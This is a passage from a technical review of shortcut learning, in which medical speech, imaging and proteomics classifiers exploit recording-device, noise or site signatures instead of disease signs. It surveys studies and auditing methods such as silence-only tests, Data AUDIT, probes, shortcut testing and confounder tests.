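| wav2vec 2.0, fine-tuned | 95.2% | 97.6% | 60.0% | 57.8% |
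| wav2vec 2.0, frozen | 54.8% | 58.3% | 55.6% | 57.8% |

Always choosing the larger group would give about 54% accuracy on UA-Speech and 53% on TORGO. Non-speech gave a higher score than speech in 13 of the 14 comparisons, though many of the differences were small. The amount of audio may explain part of this advantage, because UA-Speech has 1,323 seconds of non-speech per speaker and only 564 seconds of speech. But it can't explain why classifiers could identify dysarthria from non-speech at all. Even in the small TORGO collection, guessing by coin flip would get 14 or more of the 15 speakers right only about once in 2,000 attempts.

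Schu and colleagues attribute the frozen network's low scores on non-speech to its pretraining on noisy speech, which should make it less sensitive to noise. However, the network also scored close to chance on speech, where it failed to detect dysarthria, so its low scores on non-speech are weak evidence that it resists noise.

### Alzheimer's disease in the silences

The Pitt corpus is the most widely used English collection for detecting Alzheimer's disease from speech. Researchers recorded the original interviews between 1983 and 1988, according to *Dementia classification from spontaneous speech using wrapper-based feature selection* (2025). Most studies use the task in which participants describe a drawing called the Cookie Theft picture.

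Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech*, fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 separately on full Pitt recordings, the participants' speech and the silences. They did the same with Mandarin recordings of the same task from a Shanghai hospital. They also used ADReSS and ADReSSo, two selections of Pitt recordings that the organisers of public competitions had denoised and adjusted for volume.

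| Recordings | Full | Participant's speech | Silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitt, original | 97.2% | 90.3% | 98.9% |
| Pitt, after the researchers' own denoising | 82.0% | 77.4% | 63.1% |
| Mandarin | 81.0% | 73.5% | 57.3% |
| ADReSS | 80.7% | not tested | 56.7% |
| ADReSSo | 77.7% | not tested | 61.3% |

The silences in the original recordings were enough to identify almost every patient. About 63% of the selected Pitt participants had Alzheimer's disease, so the 63.1% accuracy after denoising is no better than always giving that diagnosis. The denoising method estimates the steady background noise at each frequency and suppresses sound below that level. The drop in accuracy suggests that most of the cue was steady noise, although the researchers adjusted the volume at the same time.

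The Mandarin result is imprecise because it comes from only 65 recordings. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 45% to 69%, so the Mandarin silences could contain a modest cue, though one much weaker than the cue in Pitt.

Liu and colleagues' score of 61.3% on ADReSSo is about three standard errors above chance, since the classes are nearly equal in size and the test covered 235 recordings. They treat the score as low, but it may mean that some cue survived the organisers' denoising. *The Unreliability of Acoustic Systems in Alzheimer's Speech Datasets* (2024) also examined ADReSSo and warns that researchers often recorded patients and controls in different acoustic settings. This problem affects features computed from sound, but can be avoided by analysing transcripts of what people said.

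*Cleaner Speech, Weaker Generalization* (Sun, Suresh Chandra and colleagues, 2026) points out that a published accuracy on "Pitt" can be hard to interpret because papers often don't distinguish the original corpus from its denoised version. The developers of the denoised version did not publish their method, so nobody can apply exactly the same processing to new recordings.

### Five more tests of clinical speech

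Jouaiti and Ma (2026), in *All I Hear is Noise?*, looked for similar cues in five clinical speech collections. One, UCLASS, contains only people who stutter, so the classifier had to predict whether the recording came from a clinic or from University College London. They used three sets of acoustic features and held back about 20% of the speakers for testing. The table gives the range of weighted F1 scores across the three feature sets. Weighted F1 averages the F1 scores of the classes in proportion to their size.

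| Collection | Prediction | Test speakers (approx.) | Full recording | Silence | Denoised silence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORGO | Dysarthria | 3 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.71–0.74 |
| UCLASS | Recording site | 26 | 0.68–0.85 | 0.71–0.89 | 0.61–0.66 |
| DAIC | Depression | 55 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.60–0.72 |
| NeuroVoz | Parkinson's disease | 22 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.48–0.62 |
| MDVR-KCL | Parkinson's disease | 7 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.54–0.87 |

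The scores for TORGO and UCLASS are the strongest, and in both, classifiers scored higher on silence than on the full recordings with every feature set. The TORGO result would be weak evidence alone, because random guessing would classify all three speakers correctly one time in eight. But it agrees with the earlier test, which covered every TORGO speaker. The UCLASS result shows that the site is detectable, but there was no diagnosis to predict, so it can't show whether the site would be useful as a shortcut.

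The evidence from the other collections is weaker. About 76% of the DAIC participants were not depressed, so always answering "not depressed" gives a weighted F1 of about 0.66, and the classifiers did not do much better on either silence or the full recordings. With two of the feature sets, they scored the same to two decimal places on the first second of an interview as on the whole interview, both before and after denoising. Most of those first seconds contain no speech. The classifiers may have learned little from either input, but a processing error is also worth ruling out.

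NeuroVoz is harder to judge. Its developers report using the same equipment and conditions for everyone, yet classifiers given only silence scored just slightly below those given full recordings. With 22 speakers, chance performance is about 0.5 with a standard error of about 0.1, so the silence scores are 1.4 to 2 standard errors above chance. In MDVR-KCL, a set of smartphone recordings, classifiers given only silence scored well below those given full recordings with all three feature sets. We would expect this if the classifiers trained on full recordings mostly used speech, but seven speakers are too few to establish that they did.

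Denoising had no consistent effect. It lowered the silence score in 11 of the 15 combinations of collection and feature set and raised it in the other four. For full recordings, it raised five scores, lowered seven and left three unchanged. In MDVR-KCL, it raised the silence score from 0.52 to 0.87 with one feature set but only from 0.59 to 0.60 with another. Jouaiti and Ma suggest that the classifiers may depend on subtle recording traits that denoising changes. With so few test speakers and only one split of the data, chance could explain much of the variation, and the study reports no error bars or chance levels. Its claim that silence "frequently matched or exceeded" full audio is accurate but makes the evidence seem more uniform than it is.

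### What silence can contain

Audio labelled as silence may still carry signs of the illness, because it can include breathing, lip noises or the ends of words. A speech detector may also miss more of a patient's speech than of a healthy person's. Jouaiti and Ma started with a strict threshold, counting sound as speech only if the detector's score reached 0.8. Slurred or quiet speech could score lower and be labelled as silence, which would help a classifier identify dysarthria from the speech itself rather than from device noise.

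Pauses could also carry real information, because people with Alzheimer's disease may take longer to find words. Liu and colleagues joined all of a participant's silences into one clip and used at most the first 35 seconds, which hid the length of each pause but could still have revealed the total when it was under 35 seconds. Pause length can't explain the 98.9%, however, because denoising leaves it unchanged, and accuracy after denoising was no better than always answering "Alzheimer's". Breathing is harder to exclude, because denoising could also have removed quiet breaths.

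A second experiment by Liu and colleagues avoids the patients' breathing and pauses. They trained a network on the participants' speech, then tested it on the interviewers' voices, labelling each interviewer with the diagnosis of the person they interviewed. The network was right 83.1% of the time on Pitt and 64.1% on the Mandarin recordings. Interviewers may speak differently to patients, for example by prompting them more. The test also appears to have included interviewers from sessions used in training, so some of the accuracy could come from recognising individual sessions. Even so, a network that had learned only how Alzheimer's disease affects a patient's voice should not have done this well on healthy interviewers.

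Even a convincing result does not show where the cue comes from. A silent stretch reflects room sound, microphone hiss, recording volume and any later processing, and each could differ between groups. Researchers can sometimes rule out one of these. Jouaiti and Ma found that loudness features had the most influence on their TORGO classifier, so they gave all the recordings the same average volume. The score on silence stayed high, at 0.92, so the classifier did not need a simple difference in volume. This left the room, the microphone and the type of noise as possible causes.

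A chance-level score with the signal removed doesn't rule out a device shortcut in the full dataset. A microphone's uneven sensitivity to different frequencies changes a loud voice far more than a quiet background, much as a camera pixel's gain error adds less in the dark. The microphone's signature may therefore be too faint to detect in silence even when it is clear in speech. Similarly, the blank background of a scan may not reveal a scanner's trace if the trace appears mainly within tissue.

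### When a cue is available but not used

A signal-free test shows whether a classifier trained on a cue alone can use it, but not whether a model trained on full recordings relies on it. In the TORGO results, for example, a classifier using MFCCs identified 88.9% of speakers from non-speech but only 57.8% from complete recordings, which contained the same non-speech. The classifier summarised each recording with a few averages and similar statistics, so the speech probably obscured the cue. The autoencoder network still reached 91.1% on complete recordings.

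Sun and colleagues trained networks on several versions of the Pitt corpus, including the original recordings, and tested them on Lu, an independent collection of 56 recordings of the same picture task. The network trained on the original recordings had the best result on the unprocessed Lu recordings, with an F1 score of 0.74 averaged over the two classes. If it had relied mainly on Pitt's background noise, it should have failed on Lu. A network trained on ADReSSo did almost as well (also 0.74 after rounding), but only when the researchers also cleaned the Lu recordings with one particular method.

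On held-out Pitt recordings, Sun and colleagues got slightly better results when they trained and tested on denoised audio than on the original. Liu and colleagues, by contrast, saw a large drop after denoising. The two groups used different denoising methods, and Sun and colleagues kept their pretrained network frozen, which may have limited how well it could learn the noise. The Lu corpus may also have a similar link between noise and diagnosis. A silence-only test on Lu would help distinguish these explanations.

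Researchers can test directly whether a model relies on noise by adding noise whose link to the diagnosis they control. In *Suppressing Noise Disparity in Training Data for Automatic Pathological Speech Detection*, Amiri and Kodrasi (2024) started with clean recordings of 50 people with Parkinson's disease and 50 healthy people. They added one noise to the patients' recordings and a similar one to the healthy speakers' recordings, such as kitchen noise for one group and living-room noise for the other. The speech was 100 times as powerful as the noise (20 decibels). A convolutional network trained on these recordings was 99.9% accurate on test speech with the same link between noise and diagnosis but only 54.1% accurate on clean speech, so it had relied on the noise even though speech was present throughout.

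The effect was much smaller when the speech was 10,000 times as powerful as the noise (40 decibels), with accuracies of 84.8% and 77.2%. To remedy the effect, the researchers equalised the noise between the two groups.

In *Beyond Decodability*, Kopar, Koudounas and colleagues (2026) added artificial noise or echo to ADReSSo recordings without changing what the participants said, then tested trained Alzheimer's classifiers on them. The classifiers used features from three pretrained speech networks. With one network, a classifier that used first-layer features changed its answer for 51% of full recordings with added noise, compared with 8% with added echo. Classifiers that used later layers were also more sensitive to noise than to echo.

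The average noise level in the original training recordings did not differ significantly between patients and controls, so a developer who compared only those averages might have concluded that noise was not a concern. Kopar and colleagues showed that adding noise can change the predictions, which matters for a clinic with a noisy room whether or not a shortcut is the cause. But the change does not prove a shortcut, because the artificial noise was far stronger than the noise in the original recordings. The estimated signal-to-noise ratio averaged more than 76 decibels in the originals and was 20 or less after noise was added. A classifier could fail under such unfamiliar conditions without having used noise to predict the diagnosis.

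### Ovarian cancer and the noise in a blood test

The same kind of test settled part of a dispute about cancer diagnosis before deep learning became common. In 2002, Petricoin and colleagues reported in *The Lancet* that a pattern of proteins in blood could reveal even early-stage ovarian cancer. They used a mass spectrometer, which turns molecules into charged particles and sorts them by mass-to-charge ratio, or m/z. Each blood sample produced a spectrum of 15,154 intensities. Software searched for a small set of m/z values that separated women with cancer from healthy women. On held-out samples, the software correctly classified all 50 cancers and 47 of 50 healthy women.

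Baggerly, Morris and Coombes (2004), in *Reproducibility of SELDI-TOF protein patterns in serum*, reanalysed this dataset and two later ones from the same group. They couldn't reproduce the *Lancet* result because the public files had undergone an irreversible correction. They found that 16 samples from women with benign disease differed from all the others in the first dataset and closely resembled those in the second, for which the group had used a different type of chip to hold the samples. The software's success in recognising benign disease may therefore have come from a change in laboratory procedure.

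The third dataset contained new samples from 162 women with cancer and 91 healthy women. Using only the signals at two m/z values, 2.79 and 245.2, a straight line could separate all the cancer samples from the healthy ones. Both values lie in a range dominated by noise from the instrument and from the chemical that helps the laser release the proteins. No protein could produce a signal at 2.79, since even the smallest amino acid has a mass of about 75.

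Baggerly and colleagues had chosen this pair from 15,154 values and had not tested it on new samples, so the search itself could have produced some of the apparent separation. But the difference between the groups at 245.2 was 27 times its standard error, far too large to result from searching that many values. They concluded that the laboratory had processed the cancer and healthy samples differently.

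The original group objected that m/z values this low lie outside the range for which they had calibrated the instrument, and that little-known small molecules might explain the pattern. The group also said they had mixed the two kinds of sample at random on each chip, which should have prevented a systematic difference. In *Bias, Randomization, and Ovarian Proteomic Data*, Baggerly, Coombes and Morris (2007) agreed that such values were unsuitable for diagnosis, but defended using them for "negative tests", which a classifier should fail if the data are sound. They also noted that by December 2004 the group had stated on its own website that the samples in the third dataset "were not randomized".

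Another disagreement was over whether a separate team's success on the third dataset, using 18 m/z values chosen from the second, counted as independent confirmation. Eighteen values picked at random also separated the third dataset almost perfectly. For 13 of the team's 18 values, the direction had also reversed, so that a signal higher in cancer patients in one dataset was higher in healthy women in the other. *Signal in noise* (2005) concluded that the method did no better than chance on the third dataset, partly because that dataset was so easy to classify. The proper baseline for chance was the score from random values.

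The group then moved to a more precise instrument, but Baggerly and colleagues found that the group had run all the healthy samples before all the cancer samples, and that a machine breakdown had mostly affected the later ones. The group replied that it had planned this order and had never claimed to randomise it. Even with a planned order, any drift in the machine during the run would separate the healthy samples from the cancer samples. Baggerly and colleagues blamed the design of the experiments, not mass spectrometry itself, and recommended publishing the run order with the data so that others could check whether it was linked to diagnosis.

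## Checking a dataset and a model for traces of the machine

A signal-free test needs a part of the recording that holds no information about the label, and many scans have no such part. The test also can't rank a dataset's attributes by how likely a model is to exploit them. If the dataset records which machine made each image, an audit can rank the attributes and doesn't need a signal-free part. Further tests can then check whether a trained model has picked up the machine's signature and whether its predictions depend on it.

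### Auditing the dataset

Pavlak, Drenkow and colleagues (2023), in *Data AUDIT*, gave utility and detectability a numerical form. Utility is the mutual information between an attribute, A, and the label, Y, which is how much uncertainty about the label disappears when the attribute is known:

utility = H(Y) − H(Y|A)

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. In the invented two-scanner dataset, half the people have cancer, so H(Y) is 1 bit, the same as for a fair coin toss. Knowing the scanner changes the odds to three to one, which leaves 0.81 bits of uncertainty, so the scanner's utility is 0.19 bits. With equal classes and equal scanners, a phi of 1 gives a utility of 1 bit, but a phi of 0.25 gives only about 0.05 bits. A utility that looks negligible can therefore reflect a link strong enough to matter. Unlike phi, mutual information works for attributes with many possible values,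 such as the year of the scan.

Detectability is harder to measure. The obvious method is to train a network to name the scanner and see how often it is right, but the network can succeed without any device signature. Suppose the two scanners produced indistinguishable images and a network could recognise cancer perfectly. It could answer "clinic" for everyone with cancer and "screening centre" for everyone else, and would be right 75% of the time. The audit therefore asks how much the network's guess, Â, reveals about the true scanner among people with the same diagnosis:

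detectability = H(Â|Y) − H(Â|A, Y)

In this example, the network gives the same answer for all 500 cancer patients, so its answers can't be used to identify which scanner each patient used, and detectability is zero.

Pavlak and colleagues tested this reasoning with a made-up attribute. They left their skin-lesion photographs unchanged and gave each one a random yes-or-no tag, making "yes" more common for malignant lesions. When the link between the tag and malignancy was strong enough, networks predicted the tag well above chance, although nothing in the pictures corresponded to it. The conditional measure correctly gave values indistinguishable from zero.

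Drenkow and colleagues later extended the method to medical text and tables of patient data, and named it G-AUDIT. For images, the procedure is:

1. List the recorded attributes, such as scanner, image size, year, age and sex.
2. Calculate each attribute's utility from the records alone, without training a model.
3. Divide the images into several parts. Hold back one part, train a network on the others to predict the attribute, and collect its predictions for the held-back part. Repeat until every image has a prediction. G-AUDIT trains separate networks for each diagnosis, so that they can't use the diagnosis as a clue.
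4. Calculate detectability from the predictions.
5. Plot detectability against utility. Attributes that score high on both are the main suspects, unless an expert recognises them as genuine signs of disease.

Both methods rescale the raw scores to allow for chance and for the number of possible values. *Data AUDIT* also tests significance by repeatedly shuffling the attribute while preserving its link with the diagnosis, then checking whether the real detectability exceeds nearly all the scores obtained after shuffling.

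Pavlak and colleagues tested how faint a trace the audit could detect by adding random noise to some of the photographs. Networks identified the noisy ones perfectly when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05 or more. At 0.01 the AUROC was 0.71, and the significance test still detected the noise. At 0.001 neither the networks nor the test detected it. If the pixel values ran from 0 to 1, 0.01 is about 2.5 grey levels on the usual 0 to 255 scale. An ideal detector should easily find that much extra noise in a large, smooth image, so a low detectability score may mean only that the network was too weak or had too few examples.

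The researchers also tried various artificial artefacts, each linked to the diagnosis at several strengths. The test detected 32 of the 36 combinations. The four it missed all used mild JPEG compression, which had almost no effect on the cancer classifiers. Among artefacts with equal utility, the more detectable ones generally caused larger losses when the link reversed.

The conditional measure cannot detect traces of the device when device and class are perfectly linked. If one scanner recorded every patient and another recorded every healthy person, each class contains only one scanner, so there are no device differences to detect within a class. Many of the early COVID-19 collections have this problem. An auditor should treat maximum utility as a warning, whatever the detectability score.

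### The skin-lesion audits

Pavlak and colleagues applied the method to 7,387 photographs from HAM10000, a popular skin-lesion dataset collected at two sites. The source of the photograph ranked as the greatest concern, ahead of skin colour and the presence of a ruler or ink markings. The researchers left age, sex and the lesion's position out of this ranking because these are clinically relevant.

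Drenkow and colleagues audited a larger collection, ISIC 2019, which has 25,331 training images. The scores explain why image size and year ranked above age and sex:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of collection | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Position on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
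| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The networks could recover each picture's original height and width even though the researchers had resized every picture to 224 by 224 pixels. This fits the earlier finding that resizing leaves marks of an image's original size, but the networks may also have recognised the camera or clinic in other ways.

Drenkow and colleagues convert utility scores, which are hard to interpret by themselves, into a possible loss of AUROC. Their calibration uses an artificial cue that a network can't miss, such as a watermark in a fixed position. They first make the watermark match the diagnosis in every image, then reverse the match in a random share of images until the watermark's utility falls to a chosen level. They train a cancer classifier on these images and test it twice, once with the same link between watermark and diagnosis as in training and once with the watermark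 indicating the wrong diagnosis in every image. Repeating this at many levels of utility gives a curve of AUROC loss against utility.

At the utility of year, height and width in ISIC 2019, AUROC fell by about 0.2, enough to reduce a score of 0.9 to 0.7. This estimate is deliberately pessimistic, because real signatures are usually harder to detect than a watermark and a new hospital is unlikely to reverse the link between signature and diagnosis for every patient. But the audit considers one attribute at a time, so its calibration could understate the risk if two attributes with modest utility together identify a clinic whose patients nearly all have the same diagnosis.

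### Probing a trained model

An audit shows which cues are in the data. To find out which of them a trained model has picked up, researchers can use a device probe. They remove the model's last layer, which turns internal features into a diagnosis, and keep the earlier layers fixed. They then train a new last layer to identify the scanner from the same features. The new layer can only take weighted sums, so it can't do much image analysis of its own. If it succeeds, the model's features must already contain information about the scanner in an accessible form.

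Drenkow and colleagues used such a probe on their skin-cancer classifiers. Its F1 score, averaged over the possible values, was 0.98 for the year of collection and 0.95 for image height. It also scored 0.77 for the patient's sex, although sex had a utility of only 0.003 and so could hardly have helped the classifier.

The same question arose for a network that detects Parkinson's disease from MRI scans. Souza, Winder and colleagues, in *Identifying biases in a multicenter MRI database for Parkinson’s disease classification*, trained it on scans from a database of 1,880 people at 41 centres, of whom 867 had the disease. The centres used 19 scanner models. Before training, the researchers removed the skull from each image, evened out gradual variations in brightness and aligned the brains to a standard template. The network was 74% accurate on 402 test scans. Probes on its features gave these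 results:

| Attribute | Possible answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner model | 19 | 79% |
| Sex | 2 | 75% |
| Centre | 41 | 71% |

The network's features thus predicted the scanner more accurately than the disease, but the raw accuracies are not directly comparable. Always answering "male" would have been right for 65% of the test scans, so the probe for sex gained only ten percentage points over that baseline. The number of scans also varied widely between centres and between scanners. The scanner probe misidentified every scan from five of the 19 scanner models, and the centre probe correctly identified only about 20 of the 41 centres.

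Souza and colleagues then tested whether the network used this information. Parkinson's disease was about equally common among the men and women in the database, so sex could not serve as a shortcut. But the disease was much more common at some centres, and on some scanners, than others. One source, OASIS, had supplied only healthy people. The researchers used a mediation analysis, which divides the association between true and predicted diagnosis into a direct part and a part that passes through a third variable, in this case the probe's guess of the centre or scanner. The part that passed through the centre was about as large as the direct part (1.50 and 1.49). The part that passed through the scanner was smaller than the direct part (0.73 and 2.00).

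These results are consistent with a shortcut but do not prove one. The probe's guess comes from the same features as the diagnosis, so it can contain information about the disease. A healthy-looking brain can lead the probe to guess OASIS even if it can't recognise that centre's scanner. *Data AUDIT* avoids this problem by comparing people with the same diagnosis. A mediation analysis can't separate the two explanations as cleanly, because it never changes the scanner while keeping the brain the same.

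### Adding mammograms from elsewhere

In a breast-screening study, a probe identified the source of the images almost perfectly, but the model's other results suggest that it made little use of the source. In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) started with 5,997 exams from a screening programme in Newfoundland and Labrador. Very few were suspicious, so the researchers added abnormal exams from two public collections, one of Chinese digital mammograms and one of scanned American films. All the negative exams still came from Newfoundland and Labrador, so every image from elsewhere in the enlarged training set was positive.

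The extra cases made the model worse at its original task. On test exams from the Canadian programme, its AUROC fell from 0.737 to 0.644 with the Chinese cases added, 0.640 with the American ones and 0.620 with both. At a fixed threshold, its sensitivity fell from 66% to between 53% and 55%, while specificity hardly changed.

The researchers looked for the cause by relabelling each exam with the dataset it came from. They used the same encoder, a pretrained network that turns an image into a list of features, and trained only a small final layer to predict the source from those features. This layer correctly identified 98.8% to 100% of the images from each source, with an average AUROC of 0.9998. They had already cropped each image to the breast, blanked the background and put the brightness on a common scale, so those steps did not remove the differences between the sources.

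Film grain and digital noise make the sources easy to tell apart, but the probe could also have relied on the cancers. The external cases were all abnormal and mostly had clear lesions, while most of the Canadian exams were normal. Training the probe only on suspicious exams from all three sources would have made the comparison fairer.

Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues conclude that source differences drew the model away from signs of disease, but their other results make strong reliance on the source unlikely. Such reliance would explain the lower sensitivity, because a model that treats foreign images as positive should give Canadian cancers lower scores. However, they also tested the models on sets that included external positives and only Canadian negatives, where a model that relied on the source would have ranked nearly all the external positives above the negatives. If only half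 the positives were external, its AUROC should have been at least 0.8, yet the models scored between 0.648 and 0.653. The features contained information about the source, but the diagnostic layer seems to have made little use of it. The new cases may instead have taught the model signs of cancer that were less useful for the subtler screening cases, although that doesn't explain why it also did poorly when the test included external cases.

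As with the web photographs, a network may recognise the source of a medical image without device noise. *Understanding Dataset Bias in Medical Imaging* (Dack and Dai, 2025) tested whether networks could identify which of four large chest X-ray collections an image came from. Each collection contributed 100,000 images, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best network reached about 99% on images cropped to the lungs with the top corners blacked out. It still reached about 89% when each image was replaced with thin outlines of the organs, which removed all the original pixel texture. Some of the outlines may differ because the patients' bodies or postures did. The device could also have affected the outlines indirectly, because another network drew them and may have drawn them differently on sharp and blurred images.

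### Encoding without reliance

A model can encode the device without relying on it, as the photoacoustic networks trained at a phi of 0 did. The diagnostic layer may give no weight to the features that a probe uses, or the effects of those features may cancel out. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, demonstrated the difference between encoding and reliance with chest X-rays and the patient's age. They trained networks on two versions of a dataset to detect fluid around the lungs. People with and without fluid had similar ages in the balanced version, while those with fluid were about 11 years older on average in the biased version.

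The researchers then compared networks from the two versions that encoded age equally well, as measured by probes with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Among people with the same true diagnosis, the odds of a positive prediction changed by only about 1.6% per decade of age for networks trained on balanced data, but by about 47% for those trained on biased data. Networks with similar probe results therefore differed greatly in how they used age.

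Brown and colleagues developed a method called shortcut testing to detect this kind of reliance. They give the network a second output that predicts age, and train it many times. Training rewards the shared features for containing information about age in some runs and penalises them for it in others, which produces networks that encode age to different degrees. If the gap between the network's performance on younger and older people consistently shrinks as the encoding weakens, the network was probably using age as a shortcut.

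With 125 networks for each version of the data, the rank correlation between a network's error in predicting age and its unfairness was −0.67 on the biased data, meaning that networks that predicted age less accurately tended to be fairer. The correlation was −0.22 on the original data, where the two groups' average ages differed by only three years, and not significantly different from zero on the balanced data.

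The researchers also tested a skin-disease classifier that was less likely to recognise acne in older people. Acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the other patients, and the classifier's features encoded age strongly, but changing that encoding had no clear effect on the age gap in recognition (correlation −0.18, p = 0.07). The training data may have included too few older people with acne, or acne may look different in them. The p-value is too close to the usual threshold of 0.05 to rule out a weak shortcut.

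Brown and colleagues studied age and race, but the method would work the same way with a second output that predicts the scanner. It requires training many networks, and the correlation means little unless they vary widely in how much they encode the scanner. A significant correlation is evidence of a shortcut, but it doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does.

### Camera traces in 47 image encoders

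More direct evidence of reliance comes from changing the machine while keeping the content fixed. Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues, in *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, did this with 47 pretrained image encoders, which developers commonly use unchanged as the basis for other systems. The encoders fell into three groups:

- 24 had learned to match images with their captions. The best known of these is OpenAI's CLIP.
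- 11 had learned to assign photographs to labelled categories.
- 12 were self-supervised, which means they had learned without labels or captions, largely by matching altered versions of the same picture.

The researchers first used probes to test whether the encoders' features contained information about how an image had been processed. They compressed, sharpened or resized photographs in known ways and trained a linear classifier on the features to identify the treatment. With the best caption-trained encoders, the classifier identified which of six JPEG compression settings had been used with over 80% accuracy, compared with about 17% by chance. The settings were mild enough that a viewer would often notice no difference. Self-supervised encoders generally gave the lowest scores.

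Ramos and colleagues collected 356,459 photographs from Flickr with records of the camera and its settings. They limited how many came from any one photographer and put all of each photographer's pictures in either the training data or the test data. People may photograph different subjects with a phone than with a dedicated camera, so the researchers also covered the central 90% of every picture. With that area covered, none of the encoders could recognise the subject much better than chance.

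Even with the mask, a probe on most of the caption-trained encoders could tell phone pictures from other camera pictures with over 70% accuracy, compared with 50% by chance. The supplement to *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* reports higher accuracy without the mask, which suggests that subject matter differs between cameras and that the mask was a useful precaution. The visible strip at the edge could reveal the lens or the phone's software as well as the sensor, so the experiment doesn't identify the source of the trace.

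Ramos and colleagues next tested whether such traces affected recognition of the subject. They used a nearest-neighbour classifier, which finds the training pictures whose features are most similar to those of a test picture and adopts their most common label. They then varied which training pictures had the same processing as the test picture:

| Condition | Pictures of the same subject | Pictures of other subjects | Effect on accuracy |
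|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Same processing | Same processing | None |
| Agreement | Same processing | Different processing | Often higher |
| Conflict | Different processing | Same processing | Often lower |
| All different | Different processing | Different processing | Slightly lower |
| Random | Random processing | Random processing | Slightly lower |

JPEG compression had the largest effect, followed by sharpening and resizing. In one example from a strongly affected encoder, four of the ten nearest pictures showed the right subject in the baseline condition, eight under agreement and two under conflict. The caption-trained encoders were the most sensitive and the self-supervised ones the least.

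The "all different" condition resembles an ordinary robustness test, in which developers train on clean pictures and test on altered ones. It produced only a small loss because the change in processing was not tied to any particular subject. A developer who ran only this test could conclude that compression hardly matters and miss the much larger effect that appears when compression and subject are correlated.

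The conflict condition is artificial, since the researchers had to prepare a different training set for each test picture. A nearest-neighbour classifier also uses the encoder's features unchanged, while a trained final layer could learn to ignore those that reflect compression if doing so improved its predictions on the training data.

For their last experiment, the researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a phone and once with an older digital camera. They gave each encoder one photograph and had it find its match, taken with the other type of camera, among pictures of other scenes. Those other pictures came from the same type of camera as the first photograph in one version of the test, and from the same type as the match in the second.

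All 47 encoders did worse in the first version, where a wrong picture could look similar because of its camera, than in the second. One encoder found almost all the matches in the second version but fewer than 85% in the first. Only the cameras differed between the versions, so this is evidence that the encoders rely on traces of the camera. The two types of camera differed greatly in age and software, though, so the effect may be smaller between two similar machines.

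Ramos and colleagues suggest that self-supervised encoders were less affected because their training makes information about processing of little use. It alters the colours, sharpness and framing of each picture and rewards the encoder for giving the altered versions similar features. Training on captions usually involves only light alterations.

To test this explanation, the researchers trained a CLIP-style encoder with and without random changes to colour and blur, as described in the supplement. The changes made a probe much worse at identifying the processing and greatly reduced the processing's effect on recognition of the subject. They reduced the camera traces less, and less consistently. SigLIP, another family of caption-trained encoders, had weaker traces than CLIP even though it was trained without heavy alterations, so the training method can't be the whole explanation.

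### Testing the predictions alone

An auditor often has only a finished model's predictions and can't retrain it or photograph the same patients again. Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, developed two tests for this situation. The partial confounder test asks whether the predictions are related to the machine once the true diagnosis is known. Its null hypothesis is that they are not:

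P(prediction, machine | diagnosis) = P(prediction | diagnosis) × P(machine | diagnosis)

The test must condition on the diagnosis because even a perfect cancer detector would give more positive predictions for the clinic's scanner, since more of the people scanned on it have cancer. In the invented dataset, the auditor shuffles the scanner names among the 500 cancer patients, and separately among the 500 healthy people. Each class keeps its split of 375 and 125, but any further connection between scanner and prediction disappears. The auditor repeats this perhaps 1,000 times and measures the association between scanner and prediction each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the association is at least as strong as in the unshuffled data.

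When the label or attribute varies continuously, the test first fits a curve to the relationship between them, then shuffles the data in a way that preserves that relationship. In simulations, false alarms stayed at the expected rate unless the data were extremely skewed. With 1,000 people, the test nearly always detected a confounder that explained about 4% of the variation in the predictions. With 100 people, the confounder had to explain about 12% for the test to have a good chance of detecting it, so a result of "no significant bias" from a small test set is only weak evidence that the model is unbiased.

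Spisak applied the test to a model that identified autism from the brain activity of 866 people scanned at many centres. The original model had an AUROC of 0.71, and its predictions depended strongly on the centre (p < 0.0001). After a standard statistical correction called ComBat, the AUROC rose to 0.75, but the test still found some dependence on the centre (p = 0.009), which the AUROC alone would not have revealed.

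The null hypothesis of the full confounder test is that the confounder entirely drives the model, so that the model's predictions have no connection with the diagnosis among people scanned on the same machine. *Data AUDIT* and the partial test look for signs of a problem, but in the full test a low p-value is the good result. It is only modest reassurance, since a model that gets most of its accuracy from the scanner and a little from the anatomy would also pass. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features?* used the partial and full tests on models trained with brain scans from the UK Biobank, a large British health study.

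A significant result on the partial test does not prove that the model learned a shortcut. The head CT networks trained only on GE scans would fail the test because of their false positives on Siemens scans, although they had not used the manufacturer as a shortcut. A difference between patients could also produce a significant result. If the clinic's cancers were more advanced, a model that used only anatomy would score them higher than the screening centre's cancers.

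Like the dataset audit, the partial test does not work when phi is 1. Everyone with the same diagnosis then used the same machine, so shuffling changes nothing and the p-value is always 1. The auditor needs test data with a weaker link between diagnosis and machine. Varying phi in the test set, as the photoacoustic study did, can show how much performance depends on that link, and scanning the same specimen on two machines removes differences between patients.

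### When nobody recorded the machine

Utility, device probes, shortcut testing and the confounder tests all depend on knowing which machine made each image. If the records are missing, an auditor has to guess from stand-ins such as image size, year or file format. These can be informative, as in the skin-lesion audit, but several cameras may share the same value, and one camera may produce several image sizes. A method that compares recorded attributes also can't flag one that nobody thought to list.

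A record of only the manufacturer can be as misleading as no record at all. For example, a dataset might come from four scanners, two from each of two manufacturers, with one scanner of each brand recording 250 patients and the other recording 250 healthy people. The manufacturer's utility is zero because each brand recorded equal numbers of both groups, so an audit by manufacturer would find nothing wrong. But the individual scanner predicts the diagnosis perfectly, and a model could exploit that link if the scanners' signatures differed.

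## Recording the same specimen on several machines

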